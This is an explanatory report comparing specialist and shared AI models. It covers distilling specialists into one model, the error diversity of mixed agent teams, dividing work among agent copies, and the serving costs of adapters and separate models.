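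A frozen copy of the model can also protect old skills. Liang and colleagues use one, and so does NVIDIA. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that NVIDIA sent 5% of the training tasks for its Super model to an earlier version of the student and the rest to specialists. In a second stage, it retired two of the specialists and used the improved student to preserve what they had taught. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 also had a frozen copy of the student among its teachers, according to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026). All these remedies require the developer to keep either examples of the old skills or a model that still has them.

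Most deployed systems avoid the problem by not changing their weights between releases. Their instances rely on written memory instead, like the notes that Anthropic's 1,000 provers shared. DeepSeek-V4, which has room for a million tokens in its context, keeps all of its earlier reasoning there during long tasks that involve tools. NVIDIA trained its search specialist to discard old search results when its context fills up, then continue.

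Some narrow jobs are exceptions. In 2025 the company behind the code editor Cursor reported that it was training its autocomplete model on users' reactions and releasing new versions several times a day. Autocomplete is unusually well suited to continual training because the suggestions are short and users accept or reject them within seconds. By contrast, it might take months to find out whether a biologist's judgment about an experiment was right.

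### What is hard to fold back in

The methods that compare weights or token probabilities work best when the models have a common ancestor. Ma and colleagues tried replacing their mathematics teacher with Qwen3-235B, a much larger model that is better at mathematics. The original teacher had raised the student's score on one competition test from 54.5% to 65.3%, but with the larger one the score fell to 51.6%. In another version of the training, the student's scores on both mathematics tests fell below 1%. The larger model wrote too differently from the student for its corrections to help.

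Different training histories can make distillation work poorly even when the models share an ancestor. Some of NVIDIA's specialists had learned from examples that the student hadn't seen, and distilling them directly gave poor results. Training the student briefly on similar examples beforehand raised its score on a test of office work from 35.3 to 46.7, close to the specialist's 49.5. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes another approach, in which the student copies how much each teacher has changed from that teacher's starting point.

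Unrelated models can still learn from each other's writing, as long as their developers can use it. NVIDIA's reasoning specialist learned this way from the DeepSeek model's solutions. Learning from text is slower and less exact than having a teacher correct every token.

It is unclear how many specialists one model can absorb. DeepSeek says its software can handle an effectively unlimited number of teachers, but this refers to storing and running them, and the student's capacity is a separate limit, as Seto and colleagues showed with phone books. Liang and colleagues' last step, which brought general reasoning up to the specialist's level, also lowered two other skills by about a point. The released models above combined roughly a dozen specialists, many of them in related subjects such as coding and tool use, so they are weak evidence about whether one model could combine the million separate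 fine-tunes that worried the objector in 2024.

Private data may be the most lasting limit on combining what models learn separately. FlexOlmo lets an organization contribute to a combined model without handing over its documents, but some of them can still be recovered from the weights. Shi and colleagues gave models the first few words of 10,000 mathematical documents and had them continue each one ten times. A model that had not been trained on the documents produced close copies of 0.1% of them, compared with 1.6% for the mathematics specialist and 0.7% for the combined model. For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend training methods with formal privacy guarantees.

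FlexOlmo works for owners who want to cooperate but can't share their data. It gives rivals no new reason to cooperate, and they would still have commercial reasons to keep their experts to themselves even if nobody could extract documents from them. Distillation doesn't help either, because a company would have to let someone else's student model learn from its specialist.

### Does branching and consolidating lead to lasting differences?

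Combining specialists into one model may undermine the case for separate lineages. DeepSeek, NVIDIA, Upstage and Xiaomi each trained specialists and then released a single model that had learned from them all. These were temporary teachers, and NVIDIA started its second generation of specialists from the shared model. All users of a released model get the same weights, however many specialists it learned from.

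These companies' results can also be read as evidence that specialization is valuable. The companies wanted a generalist, yet they found that separate models learned better than one model trained on everything at once. Combining specialists also loses some of what they learned, especially where a specialist has gained new knowledge. A customer who cares about only one subject might prefer the specialist, and a developer that has already trained it could sell it at little extra cost.

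The first reading seems stronger within a single company. The losses from combining models are mostly small, and the company can order its teams to start from the same model, keep their training examples and hand over their models. It would probably keep a specialist separate only if that specialist had to be smaller or had learned more than the shared model could hold. The second reading is more plausible between companies. Two rivals that fine-tune the same open model on private data could technically combine the results, but neither has much reason to, and combining them gets harder the longer they train separately.

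## Do teams of language models gain from being different?

Even if the laboratory-software company merges its specialists into one model, it could still use that model as part of a team. It might have Claude, GPT and Gemini all review the same program. Or it might tell three copies of one model to review it as a security expert, a statistician and a cautious engineer. Either way, the members do the same job, so the company is hoping for error diversity, meaning that they make different mistakes. It could also divide the labor by having each agent write a different part of the program.

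### Different instructions or different models?

In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of plain copies with teams that varied in instructions, in models or in both. They varied the instructions by giving each agent a persona, such as an expert mathematician or a careful logician. They used three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights (Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral) and seven tests of mathematics, logic, science, medicine and common sense. The teams had 2 to 16 agents, which either voted once or debated for four rounds.

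| Team | Best score by vote | Best score by debate | Agents needed to match 16 copies (vote, debate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies with the same instructions | 65.5 | 65.5 | 16, 16 |
| One model, different personas | 66.0 | 66.1 | 8, 12 |
| Different models, same instructions | 71.5 | 71.3 | 4, 4 |
| Different models and personas | 76.9 | 77.4 | 2, 2 |

When all the agents ran one model, personas raised the best score by about half a point. Using different models raised it by about six points. Two agents that differed in both model and persona scored 67.7 by vote, while sixteen identical agents scored 65.3.

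However, the score for sixteen copies is an average over the three models, so it doesn't show that two different agents would beat sixteen copies of the best one. Also, when two agents vote and disagree, there is no majority to cancel out an error. If a coin flip decides, the pair's expected score is the average of its members' scores, so the result for voting pairs probably depends on which models and personas they had. This problem doesn't affect the larger mixed teams or the pairs that debated.

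Personas helped teams that already mixed models much more than they helped teams of copies, raising the best score by about five points. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, giving different personas to eight agents drawn from the three models raised their score from 90.5% to 93.7% when they voted and from 75.4% to 85.7% when they debated. These scores are consistent with a sample of about 126 questions, so the gain with voting is about four more correct answers. Averaged over all seven tests, personas added 7.0 points for eight agents with voting and 4.5 with debate. It is unclear why personas helped mixed teams so much more.

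### Effective channels

Yang and colleagues explain these results with the idea of effective channels. A channel is a source of evidence about the answer that doesn't just repeat the others. Two agents that solve a problem with the same algebra count as roughly one channel, but they count as two if one of them uses geometry instead.

Suppose that answering a question takes several pieces of evidence, and each new channel has a probability α of finding any piece that is still missing. After K channels, the chance that a given piece is still missing is (1 − α)ᴷ, which is never more than e^(−αK). On average, the team therefore recovers at least this share of the information it needs:

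1 − e^(−αK)

If α is 0.3, one channel recovers at least 26%, two recover 45%, four recover 70% and eight recover 91%. Each extra channel adds less than the one before, and adding more copies barely increases K. If sixteen copies amounted to only 1.2 channels, the minimum would be about 30%, compared with 45% for two agents that work in separate ways. In the experiments, teams of copies stopped improving at about four agents and varied teams at about eight.

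The formula assumes that all pieces of evidence are equally easy to find and that channels find them independently. It explains the shape of the curve better than it predicts a particular team's score.

Nobody can observe K directly, so Yang and colleagues estimated it from what the agents wrote. They converted each agent's reasoning into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated how many distinct directions the lists pointed in. The estimate, K*, is 1 if all the texts match and equals the number of agents if the texts have nothing in common. Two texts with a similarity of 0.9 out of a maximum of 1 count as about 1.22 channels.

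These are the results for ARC, a test of school science:

| Team | K* | Accuracy by vote |
|---|---|---|
| Copies with the same instructions | 1.20 | 81.3% |
| One model, different personas | 1.35 | 81.5% |
| Different models, same instructions | 1.25 | 83.8% |
| Different models and personas | 1.52 | 87.5% |

Personas alone raised K* more than three times as much as different models did, but they barely improved accuracy, and they lowered it by 0.7 points when the agents debated. A persona seems to change how an agent writes more than which questions it gets wrong. A copy that reviews code as a security expert might therefore write a distinctive report but miss the same bugs as the other copies. Yang and colleagues find that the most accurate teams tend to have more variety among their correct lines of reasoning than among their wrong ones.

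### Picking out the best answer

Earlier experiments on mixed teams seemed to contradict each other. Mixture-of-Agents, a design from 2024, has several models draft an answer and another model blend the drafts. It reportedly gave better results than any single model. In 2025 Li and colleagues tested Self-MoA, a version that blends repeated drafts from one strong model, and it beat the mixture on all their benchmarks. In *When Agents Disagree* (2026), Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev try to reconcile the two results.

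They start from the fact that a mixed team usually includes some weaker models. Its average answer is then worse than the strongest model's, but its best answer may be better. Let M be the average quality of the team's answers, and O the quality of its best answer to each question, averaged over questions. Let s be the skill of whoever picks the final answer, where 0 means choosing at random and 1 means always finding the best. The expected quality of the final answer is

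Q = sO + (1 − s)M

Now suppose that copies of the strongest model all give answers of quality μ, so that there is nothing to choose between them. The mixed team does better only if s is above

s* = (μ − M) / (O − M)

For example, if a mixed team's answers average 70 points, its best answers average 85, and the strongest model averages 76, then s* is (76 − 70)/(85 − 70) = 0.4. If the picker's skill is below 0.4, the company should use the strongest model alone. Maryanskyy and colleagues call this the selection bottleneck.

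The test covered 42 open-ended tasks, from fixing software to writing courtroom dialogue. Each team had three members. Model judges compared the team's final answer with a single answer from Claude Opus, so a score of 0.5 means the team did no better than one instance.

| Team | How the team settled on an answer | Score from original judges | Score from independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku | Judges picked one | 0.93 | 0.73 |
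| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judges picked one | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | The agents voted | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Another model blended the answers | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Three copies of Opus | Judges picked one | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The original judges inflated some of these scores, because the same three models picked a team's answer and then graded it. Two models that hadn't helped pick the answers still scored the mixed teams higher, but by much less. Only one of the original judges, a DeepSeek model, came from a company that had made none of the agents, and it scored the three copies of Opus higher (0.619) than the team of Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini (0.595).

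Blending did badly, which fits Self-MoA's success, since Li and colleagues' mixed teams also blended their answers. But the original Mixture-of-Agents blended answers too, and there the mixture won. Maryanskyy and colleagues hypothesize that its repeated rounds of refinement worked partly by selecting good answers, but they tested only a single round of blending.

Replacing GPT-5.4 with Haiku, a smaller Claude model, raised the team's score and cut its cost by 60%. The researchers think a weaker member may make the best answer easier to spot. But they had not planned this comparison, and the swap also removed OpenAI's model from the team, so Haiku's weakness may not be the reason the score rose.

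If the selection bottleneck is real, the laboratory-software company should gain more from a mixed team of coders than from one of biologists. The company can test the programs to pick the best one, but it may have no quick way to tell which of three interpretations of an experiment is right.

### How many independent opinions does a team have?

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how much agents add as a team grows to 30 members. Maximilien Ringelmann was a French researcher whose name is attached to the finding that people contribute less each when they work in larger groups. For language models, the cause is agreement instead of laziness. If ρ is the correlation between the agents' answers, a team of N is worth

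N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With ρ at 0.85, thirty agents are worth about 1.17. If ρ stays the same as the team grows, N_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, which in this case is 1.18.

When copies of Qwen 2.5 7B debated, ρ stayed about the same, so each test had a ceiling. The researchers then built teams with equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents.

| Test | Ceiling for one model | Ceiling for three models |
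|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard (difficult multiple-choice questions) | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| GSM-Hard (arithmetic problems with awkward numbers) | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Mixing models raised the ceilings by roughly half but didn't remove them. On these tests, even a very large team made up of three kinds of agent would be worth fewer than three independent agents. Models from different developers apparently don't differ much. Maryanskyy and colleagues report something similar from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. In 57,477 comparisons, people declared a tie 34.9% of the time when the models came from the same family and 28.8% when they didn't.

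Some of this agreement is harmless, because agents that all answer a question correctly will agree. Working alone, a version of Qwen3 8B that reasons at length before answering got 87.2% of the MMLU-Hard questions right, and a debating team of its copies was worth barely more than one agent. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes on such questions for a team to correct.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also tested whether copies learn anything from debating each other. Agents either saw their teammates' answers and could revise their own, or reread only their own answers. A single agent solved about 10% of the GSM-Hard problems. Debate raised this by 16.4 percentage points and rereading by 18.2. Most of the benefit that people credit to debate among copies therefore seems to come from rereading and from combining the answers. Debate also used 10 to 45 times as many input tokens per independent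 agent that it was equivalent to.

A developer can choose members that make different mistakes. Teng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Models Work Well Together?*, tried this with eleven models of 7 to 9 billion weights. For each pair they calculated

(ad − bc) / (ad + bc)

where a is the number of questions both models got right, d is the number both got wrong, and b and c are the numbers only one of them got right. If a is 60, d is 20, and b and c are 10 each, the result is 1,100/1,300 = 0.85, so the two models fail together far more often than chance would predict. The researchers then looked for teams of three with high accuracy, low scores on this measure and different patterns of confidence.

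| Team of three | Average over seven tests |
|---|---|
| Best single model, sampled three times | 71.9 |
| Three models chosen at random | 71.9 |
| Three most accurate models | 74.7 |
| Three models chosen for accuracy and difference | 75.5 |

Most of the improvement came from using three good models instead of one, and choosing them for their differences added only 0.8 points. On four of the seven tests, both methods chose the same team. The strongest models also tended to be similar, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found on a larger scale. GPT-4o, a larger model from 2024, scored 79.1 alone, so a company that could afford a stronger model would have done better to buy it than to build a team of small ones.

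### Sharing notes during the work

Voting and judging combine answers only after the agents have finished. *AgentFugue* (Hu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) lets agents help each other while they work. All attempt the same task, such as tracking down an obscure fact online, and none has a special role. Whenever an agent has filled a set amount of context, another model summarizes what it has established, tried and ruled out. The other agents see the summary and can ask for details.

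The researchers compared this with a more conventional team, in which a lead agent creates helpers and assigns them subtasks. Every agent had the same tools and the same limit on its work.

| Model | One agent | Two agents, with a lead that assigns subtasks | Two agents that share notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 45.2 | 49.0 | 54.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.0 | 57.6 | 65.0 |

Averaged over three difficult tests, copies that shared notes did clearly better than copies with assigned subtasks. The comparison isn't quite even, because the note-sharing system included an extra 9-billion-weight model that the researchers had trained for the purpose. It also condensed each agent's own history, so some of the gain probably came from better memory.

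In teams of up to eight copies of Qwen, the agents' average accuracy rose with team size up to about five, and each agent needed fewer searches because it could use what the others had found. The copies' attempts still varied a lot, and they included the right answer more often than the team picked it. These teams therefore had a selection bottleneck even though their members were identical. Maryanskyy and colleagues' assumption that copies leave a judge nothing to choose between doesn't hold for a long search, though it may hold for a short essay.

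Hu and colleagues then started with one Qwen agent and added DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2.5, one at a time. Every model did better in the full team than alone. The weaker ones gained more than ten points, and Kimi, the strongest, gained a few. The agents also consulted one another's notes several times as often as the copies had, and a smaller mixed team found the right answer as often as the largest team of copies. But all three added models were better than Qwen at this kind of search, so some of the mixed team's advantage must come from having stronger members. The experiment can't separate this from the benefit of mixing different models.

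### Dividing a job among copies

When each agent does a different part of a job, the main benefit is speed, and that depends on how much of the work can happen at once. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, gave programming projects with twenty subtasks to teams of one to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. According to Amdahl's law, a team of n agents can be at most

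1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

times as fast as one agent, where p is the share of the work that can run in parallel. For five agents, the limit is 3.57 if p is 0.9 and only 1.19 if p is 0.2.

As predicted, teams gained most on the projects with the most independent subtasks, although GPT and Gemini teams fell short of the limit. Speed also depended on who assigned the subtasks. When the researchers assigned them in advance, the median team was 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. When agents chose their own, the median team was slower than a single agent, at 0.88 times its speed.

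The self-organizing agents edited the same file at the same time, rewrote each other's work, and started on functions before the parts those functions depended on were ready. Their median number of failed tests was 19, compared with 4 for teams with assigned subtasks. But the self-organizing agents wasted less time waiting for slow teammates, because any free agent could pick up unfinished work.

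On the projects with the fewest independent parts, teams with assigned subtasks also used an average of 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent and finished only 1.13 times as fast.

Anthropic had similar trouble when it set out to produce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic reports that the agents in its early attempts soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Those attempts supplied only about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate.

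The attempt that succeeded used Prove2Me, a platform by Tianyi Peng of Columbia University and others. It kept a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies. Agents used the graph to decide what to prove next, which let many agents work at once without keeping the whole project in context. The platform also stored statements separately from proofs, which made checking faster.

Dozens of Claude agents finished the proof in 11 days. According to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory where Peng works, it contains 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. That is more than five times the size of Lean's main library of mathematics. In one sample of Claude's reasoning from Anthropic's timeline of the project, Claude works through an example to check that a statement already on the platform is true before relying on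 it.

Anthropic later assigned 1,000 provers, all copies of one model, to the same theorem, and they took about a ninth of the time. They also had a lead agent and a different shared database, so team size was not the only change.

Programmers can now set up smaller teams of this kind themselves. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a setting in Claude Code that lets a lead agent assign research, debugging and building to teammates that work in parallel.

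Specialist weights may have played a larger part at Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics. In October 2026 it announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups. Dozens of agents produced it in 24 days under the direction of the company's staff. ZenML's *Formal Verification and Verified AI for Mathematical Reasoning at Scale* (2025) describes an earlier Axiom system that used models with extra training on Lean and repeatedly split a goal into smaller ones. That system scored 120 out of 120 on the 2025 Putnam exam, a very hard mathematics competition for university students. The best language model that wrote its proofs in ordinary prose scored 103.

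If the October agents had similar training, their weights would differ from a general model's but not necessarily from one another's, because a company can fill a whole team with copies of one specialist model.

### How much of the gain comes from parallel work?

Genewein and colleagues list large groups of agents as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, although they think the gains in present teams often come from parallel work. This looks right for divided labor, since the programming teams and the 1,000 provers were copies that saved time by working on many independent pieces at once. The programming experiments also suggest that these gains disappear quickly when the pieces depend on each other or when nobody tracks who is doing what.

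The claim is less accurate for teams whose members all attempt the same problem. Mixing models added about three points in Teng and colleagues' tests and six in Yang and colleagues', compared with the same number of samples from one model. Running more copies in parallel wouldn't have produced those gains, since scores had mostly stopped improving after four copies. Copies also gained more from sharing notes than from only working in parallel. In Hu and colleagues' tests, two DeepSeek agents that shared notes averaged 65.0, while two that searched separately and combined their findings at the end averaged 57.3.

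Most of the evidence for mixing models comes from small models on questions with short answers, so it may not carry over to frontier models on long projects. Maryanskyy and colleagues used much stronger models and still found an advantage from mixing, but it shrank by more than half when independent judges did the scoring.

The evidence for giving copies different roles is weaker. With the number of calls held equal, personas on a single model added half a point, and a lead with helpers did worse than two equals sharing notes. But a persona is a minimal role. A reviewer that has its own tools and starts with an empty context, without the coder's reasoning, might catch mistakes that a coder told to check its own work would miss. A fair test would compare the team with one agent that does the whole job and gets as many tokens as the coder, the reviewer and the biologist use together.

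## What does it cost to run many specialists instead of one shared model?

A team of different models may catch more mistakes than a team of copies, but it usually costs more to run because copies can share much of the computing.

### Why one busy model is cheaper than ten quiet ones

A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's active weights from memory. One read can serve many conversations, so developers group requests into batches and generate a token for every request in the batch each time the chip reads the weights.

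Suppose the laboratory-software company runs a dense model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, on an NVIDIA H100 chip. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives the H100's memory speed as 3.35 terabytes a second, so reading the 70 GB of weights takes about 21 milliseconds. Split across a batch of 100 requests, that is 0.21 ms of chip time per token.

Suppose the company replaces this model with ten specialists of the same size, and each gets ten of the 100 requests. Each specialist needs its own chip, and each 21 ms reading produces only ten tokens, so the chip time per token rises to 2.1 ms. Users wait no longer, but the company pays for ten chips instead of one. NVIDIA's newer B200 reads 8 terabytes a second, which would cut all these times by more than half, but the ten specialists would still cost ten times as much as the shared model.

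With enough demand, this penalty disappears. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the chip time per token as

t = max( pN / (bB), 2N / C )

where N is the number of weights, p is the bytes per weight, b is the number of requests in the batch, B is the memory speed and C is the number of arithmetic operations the chip can do per second. The first term is the time spent reading weights, which the batch shares. The second is the time spent on arithmetic, which every token needs for itself. An H100 can do about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the arithmetic takes 0.07 ms per token in this example. The reading time falls to the same level when the batch reaches about 300 requests. Beyond that, adding requests to a batch saves nothing, and the company may as well send them to another chip.

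| Requests at any moment | Chip time per token, one shared model | Chip time per token, ten separate models |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.21 ms | 2.1 ms |
| 1,000 | 0.07 ms | 0.21 ms |
| 3,000 | 0.07 ms | 0.07 ms |

The example leaves out several things, including the time the chip spends reading its stored record of each conversation. Requests can't share these records, so batching saves less when conversations are long. Chen, Ye and colleagues measured this in *Punica* (2023) by raising the batch size from 1 request to 32. The time to produce the next token for the whole batch rose from 11 ms to 13 ms with short texts, and from 17 ms to 34 ms with longer ones. Batching therefore cut the chip time per token about 27-fold with short texts and 16-fold with longer ones.

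These records also take up memory. An H100 has 80 GB, so a 70 GB model leaves 10 GB, or only 100 MB for each of 100 conversations. A real provider would probably spread the model over several chips, but the chips would then need time to communicate.

Batching also saves little while a model reads its instructions and documents, because the model processes many tokens at once and already keeps the chip busy. A reviewer that reads a long program and writes a short verdict would therefore lose less efficiency from having its own model than a coder that writes the program.

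In a mixture-of-experts model, a small batch doesn't use every expert. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 16 of its 896 routed experts for each token. By Erdil's formula, which assumes that the router picks experts evenly and independently, a batch of 10 requests would use about 16% of the experts and a batch of 100 would use about 84%. Splitting 100 requests among ten such models would therefore only double the expert weights read per token. But Kimi stores about 27 times as many weights as it uses for a token, so pooling requests keeps helping until the batch is roughly 27 times as large, or around 8,000 requests on H100s. To run as cheaply as one shared model, ten specialists of that size would each need around 8,000 requests at any moment, or 80,000 in total, and few specialties are likely to have that much demand.

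### Thousands of adapters on one model

Adapters avoid most of this penalty. In the formula for an adapted model, W₀x + BAx, only B and A differ between specialists, so a server can compute W₀x for the whole batch at once, then add each request's own BAx.

Two systems from 2023 showed that this works on a large scale. Chen and colleagues wrote software that lets a chip keep one copy of the main weights and serve requests for many adapters in the same batch. It produced 12 times as many tokens as existing systems on the same chips and added only 2 ms to the time for each token. A batch of requests for different adapters ran almost as fast as a batch of requests for the same adapter.

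*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to thousands of adapters on one machine. It stores the adapters in the computer's ordinary memory and copies them to the chip as requests come in. It uses the queue to predict which adapters the next batch will need, so they are usually ready in time.

Sheng and colleagues also explain why an older method is worse for serving many specialists. A developer can add BA to W₀ in advance, which produces an ordinary model with no extra work per token. This is efficient for one specialist, but ten specialists made this way are ten full-sized models, and requests to different specialists can't share a batch.

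Chen and colleagues put the size of an adapter at 0.1% to 1% of the model. In the company's case, ten adapters at 1% each would add 7 GB to the 70 GB that the chip reads. Reading all 77 GB would take 23 ms, or 0.23 ms per token with 100 requests.

| What serves the 100 requests | Weights read in total | Chip time per token |
|---|---|---|
| One 70 GB generalist | 70 GB | 0.21 ms |
| One 70 GB model with ten adapters | 77 GB | 0.23 ms |
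| Ten 70 GB specialists | 700 GB | 2.1 ms |
| Ten 7 GB specialists | 70 GB | 0.21 ms |

The last row shows that separate models can also be cheap if they are small. Ten specialists, each a tenth of the generalist's size, lose the benefit of sharing but have much less to read, and the two effects cancel out. With plenty of demand, they would cost a tenth as much as the generalist because they also do a tenth of the arithmetic. An adapter can't provide this saving because it needs the whole shared model to run.

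Companies already run thousands of specialized models as adapters on a shared base, according to the survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026). The number of adapters that fit on a chip is still growing. *Scute* (2026) presents a system for two unusually small kinds of adapter, which take up a few megabytes or less per customer. One RTX A6000, a workstation chip, held adapters for 1,024 customers at once. It handled 1.5 times as many requests within a set time limit as it did after the researchers converted the same adapters to the common low-rank kind.

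Adapters still compete for chip memory with the main weights and the conversation records. According to *InfiniLoRA* (2026), this is hardest to manage while models are writing, because batches are large and answer lengths are unpredictable. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) reports that mixing adapters of different sizes can also slow a server down badly. It proposes placing adapters on chips according to their size and popularity, which doubled throughput in the best case and cut the number of chips needed by up to half.

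These costs are small compared with a tenfold penalty, so a company that wants many specialists has a strong reason to make them as small changes to one shared model. A separate full-sized lineage needs its own chips, which can be worthwhile if it has enough users to fill its batches or has learned more than an adapter can hold. Otherwise, the specialists most likely to be worth separate weights are much smaller than the generalist they replace.

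### When does a specialist pay for itself?

A specialist is worth making if

(s + v) × Q > F + M

where s is the saving in running costs per query, v is the extra value of its answers per query, Q is the number of queries it handles before it becomes obsolete, F is the cost of making it and M is the cost of maintaining it.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a query costs the company 2 cents with a generalist and 0.5 cents with a small biology model that answers equally well. The biology model costs $80,000 to train and test, and $20,000 to maintain over its lifetime. It saves 1.5 cents per query, so it pays for itself after about 6.7 million queries. That takes almost seven months at a million queries a month, and five and a half years at 100,000 a month.

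Better answers can matter more than lower costs. If the biology model also catches mistakes, and catching them is worth 3.5 cents per query to customers, the total gain is 5 cents per query and the model recovers its cost after only 2 million queries. An adapter doesn't reduce running costs, but it can still pay for itself through better answers, and it is usually much cheaper to make.

Training a small language model from scratch takes far more use to justify. Training the one-billion-weight specialist in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* costs more than fine-tuning the 3-billion-weight model, and the savings from running the smaller model cover the difference after about a trillion tokens. At a million queries a day and 1,000 tokens per query, that takes almost three years. It takes this long partly because a 3-billion-weight model is already cheap to run. A specialist that replaced a much larger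 model would save more per token.

The same calculation applies to models that specialize in a place. In *Multimodality as Supervision*, Singh, Garjani and colleagues (2026) trained vision models for particular buildings, as a household robot might need. They collected images and depth measurements inside each building and trained a model to predict one kind of data from another. They then used examples from other buildings to teach it tasks such as labeling objects.

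In one test with five simulated houses, a small specialist scored 61.0 at labeling objects, compared with 54.5 for the best of the larger generalists. The larger design takes four times as much computing to run. Singh and colleagues note that a developer has to train a new specialist for each space, but that the computing saved over repeated use of the smaller model can make up for this training.

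Training the small specialist model took 64 H100s about seven hours, or 448 chip-hours. Running it takes a quarter of the computing time that the generalist needs, so it makes up for its training once the generalist would have used about 600 chip-hours. If one H100 could run the generalist for 100 robots at once, which is an invented figure, a hospital with 100 robots would reach that point in 25 days, but a family with one robot would need almost seven years.

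This estimate leaves out the cost of collecting the data and the value of the specialist's better accuracy, which might be the main reason to buy it. The specialist also partly depends on generalists, because some of its training consisted of imitating the outputs of general vision models, which somebody still has to pay to develop.

### Testing and retraining

Adapters make specialists cheap to store and run, but not much cheaper to test. A small change in weights can have a large effect on behavior, and narrow training can make a model forget what it learned earlier. Before releasing a biology adapter, a company would have to check that the adapted model still refuses to help with dangerous experiments, keeps customers' data private and admits when it doesn't know something. Even if the original model passed these tests, the fine-tuned one may fail them.

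The cost of testing therefore grows with the number of variants. If a round of safety tests costs $10,000 (another invented figure), testing a thousand adapters costs $10 million, compared with $10,000 for one generalist. Automation would greatly reduce this cost, and a specialist that only a few trained employees can use may need fewer checks than a public chatbot. But for specialists with few users, testing could easily cost more than computing. Giving copies different instructions can cause problems too, but an instruction file is easier to inspect than weights, and the company can undo a bad change immediately.

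The company also has to update its specialists whenever it changes the base model they share. Even if it can carry the old changes over without retraining, it still has to test the results. With ten specialists and three new base models a year, the company would have to make and test 30 updates a year.

The company could leave some specialists on the old base model, but it would lose part of the saving from sharing. If the 100 requests split evenly between the old and new models, each 70 GB read serves only 50 requests, and the chip time per token doubles to 0.42 ms. The company therefore has a reason to move all its specialists to the new model together, or to upgrade less often.

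### How quickly does a cheaper specialist become obsolete?

The break-even rule depends heavily on how long the specialist stays useful, and general models are quickly getting cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

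At that rate, a generalist that costs twice as much as a specialist falls to the specialist's price in a little over three months, rather than the six months implied by Genewein and colleagues' minimum estimate.

The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new. Roodman and Bye estimate that it falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later, possibly because companies can charge extra until competitors catch up. A specialist that cheaply does what otherwise only the best generalists can do may therefore lose its price advantage especially quickly.

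The table applies these rates to the hypothetical biology model, which costs 0.5 cents per query and replaces a generalist that starts at 2 cents. It assumes that the generalist's price falls steadily, the specialist's stays the same, and the company makes a million queries a month.

| Yearly fall in the generalist's price | Time until the specialist is no longer cheaper | Total saving by then | Monthly queries needed to recover $100,000 |
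|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7-fold | 10.7 months | $63,000 | 1.6 million |
| 13-fold | 6.5 months | $38,000 | 2.6 million |
| 75-fold | 3.9 months | $22,000 | 4.5 million |

The company would have recovered the cost of the model in seven months if prices had stayed constant. If prices fall, even at the slowest of the three rates, it never recovers the cost unless it has more queries.

The table probably overstates the problem somewhat, because better chips and software would reduce the specialist's running costs too. How fast prices fall is also uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy. Another expected the full cost of finished work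 to fall much more slowly, because it includes retries, checking and a person's approval. If checking makes up most of the company's costs, a cheaper model of either kind won't save it much.

Falling prices for general models are a much weaker argument against specialists that have information those models lack, such as the results of private experiments. However cheap a generalist becomes, it makes these specialists obsolete only when it can match their answers.

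Defenders of specialists can also reply that the same progress makes specialists cheaper to renew. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* argues that the case for training small specialists gets stronger as training gets cheaper. Developers are also learning to share the cost of training adapters, much as they share the cost of running them. *MARLaaS* (2026) describes a system that uses reinforcement learning to train adapters for several customers on one shared model. Chips often sit idle in such training while a model waits for a search engine or another tool to respond. The system reduces this idle time by running several adapters' tasks in the same batch.

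This reply is partly right. If the saving per query and the cost of making a specialist both fall 13-fold, the break-even point stays the same. In the invented example, the biology model would cost $7,700 in total and save about 0.12 cents per query, so it would still need 6.7 million queries to break even. Lower prices would probably bring in more queries, making that number easier to reach. But part of the $100,000 pays people to collect data and judge the model's answers, and their wages won't fall 13-fold, so the break-even point will tend to rise unless AI takes over that work too.

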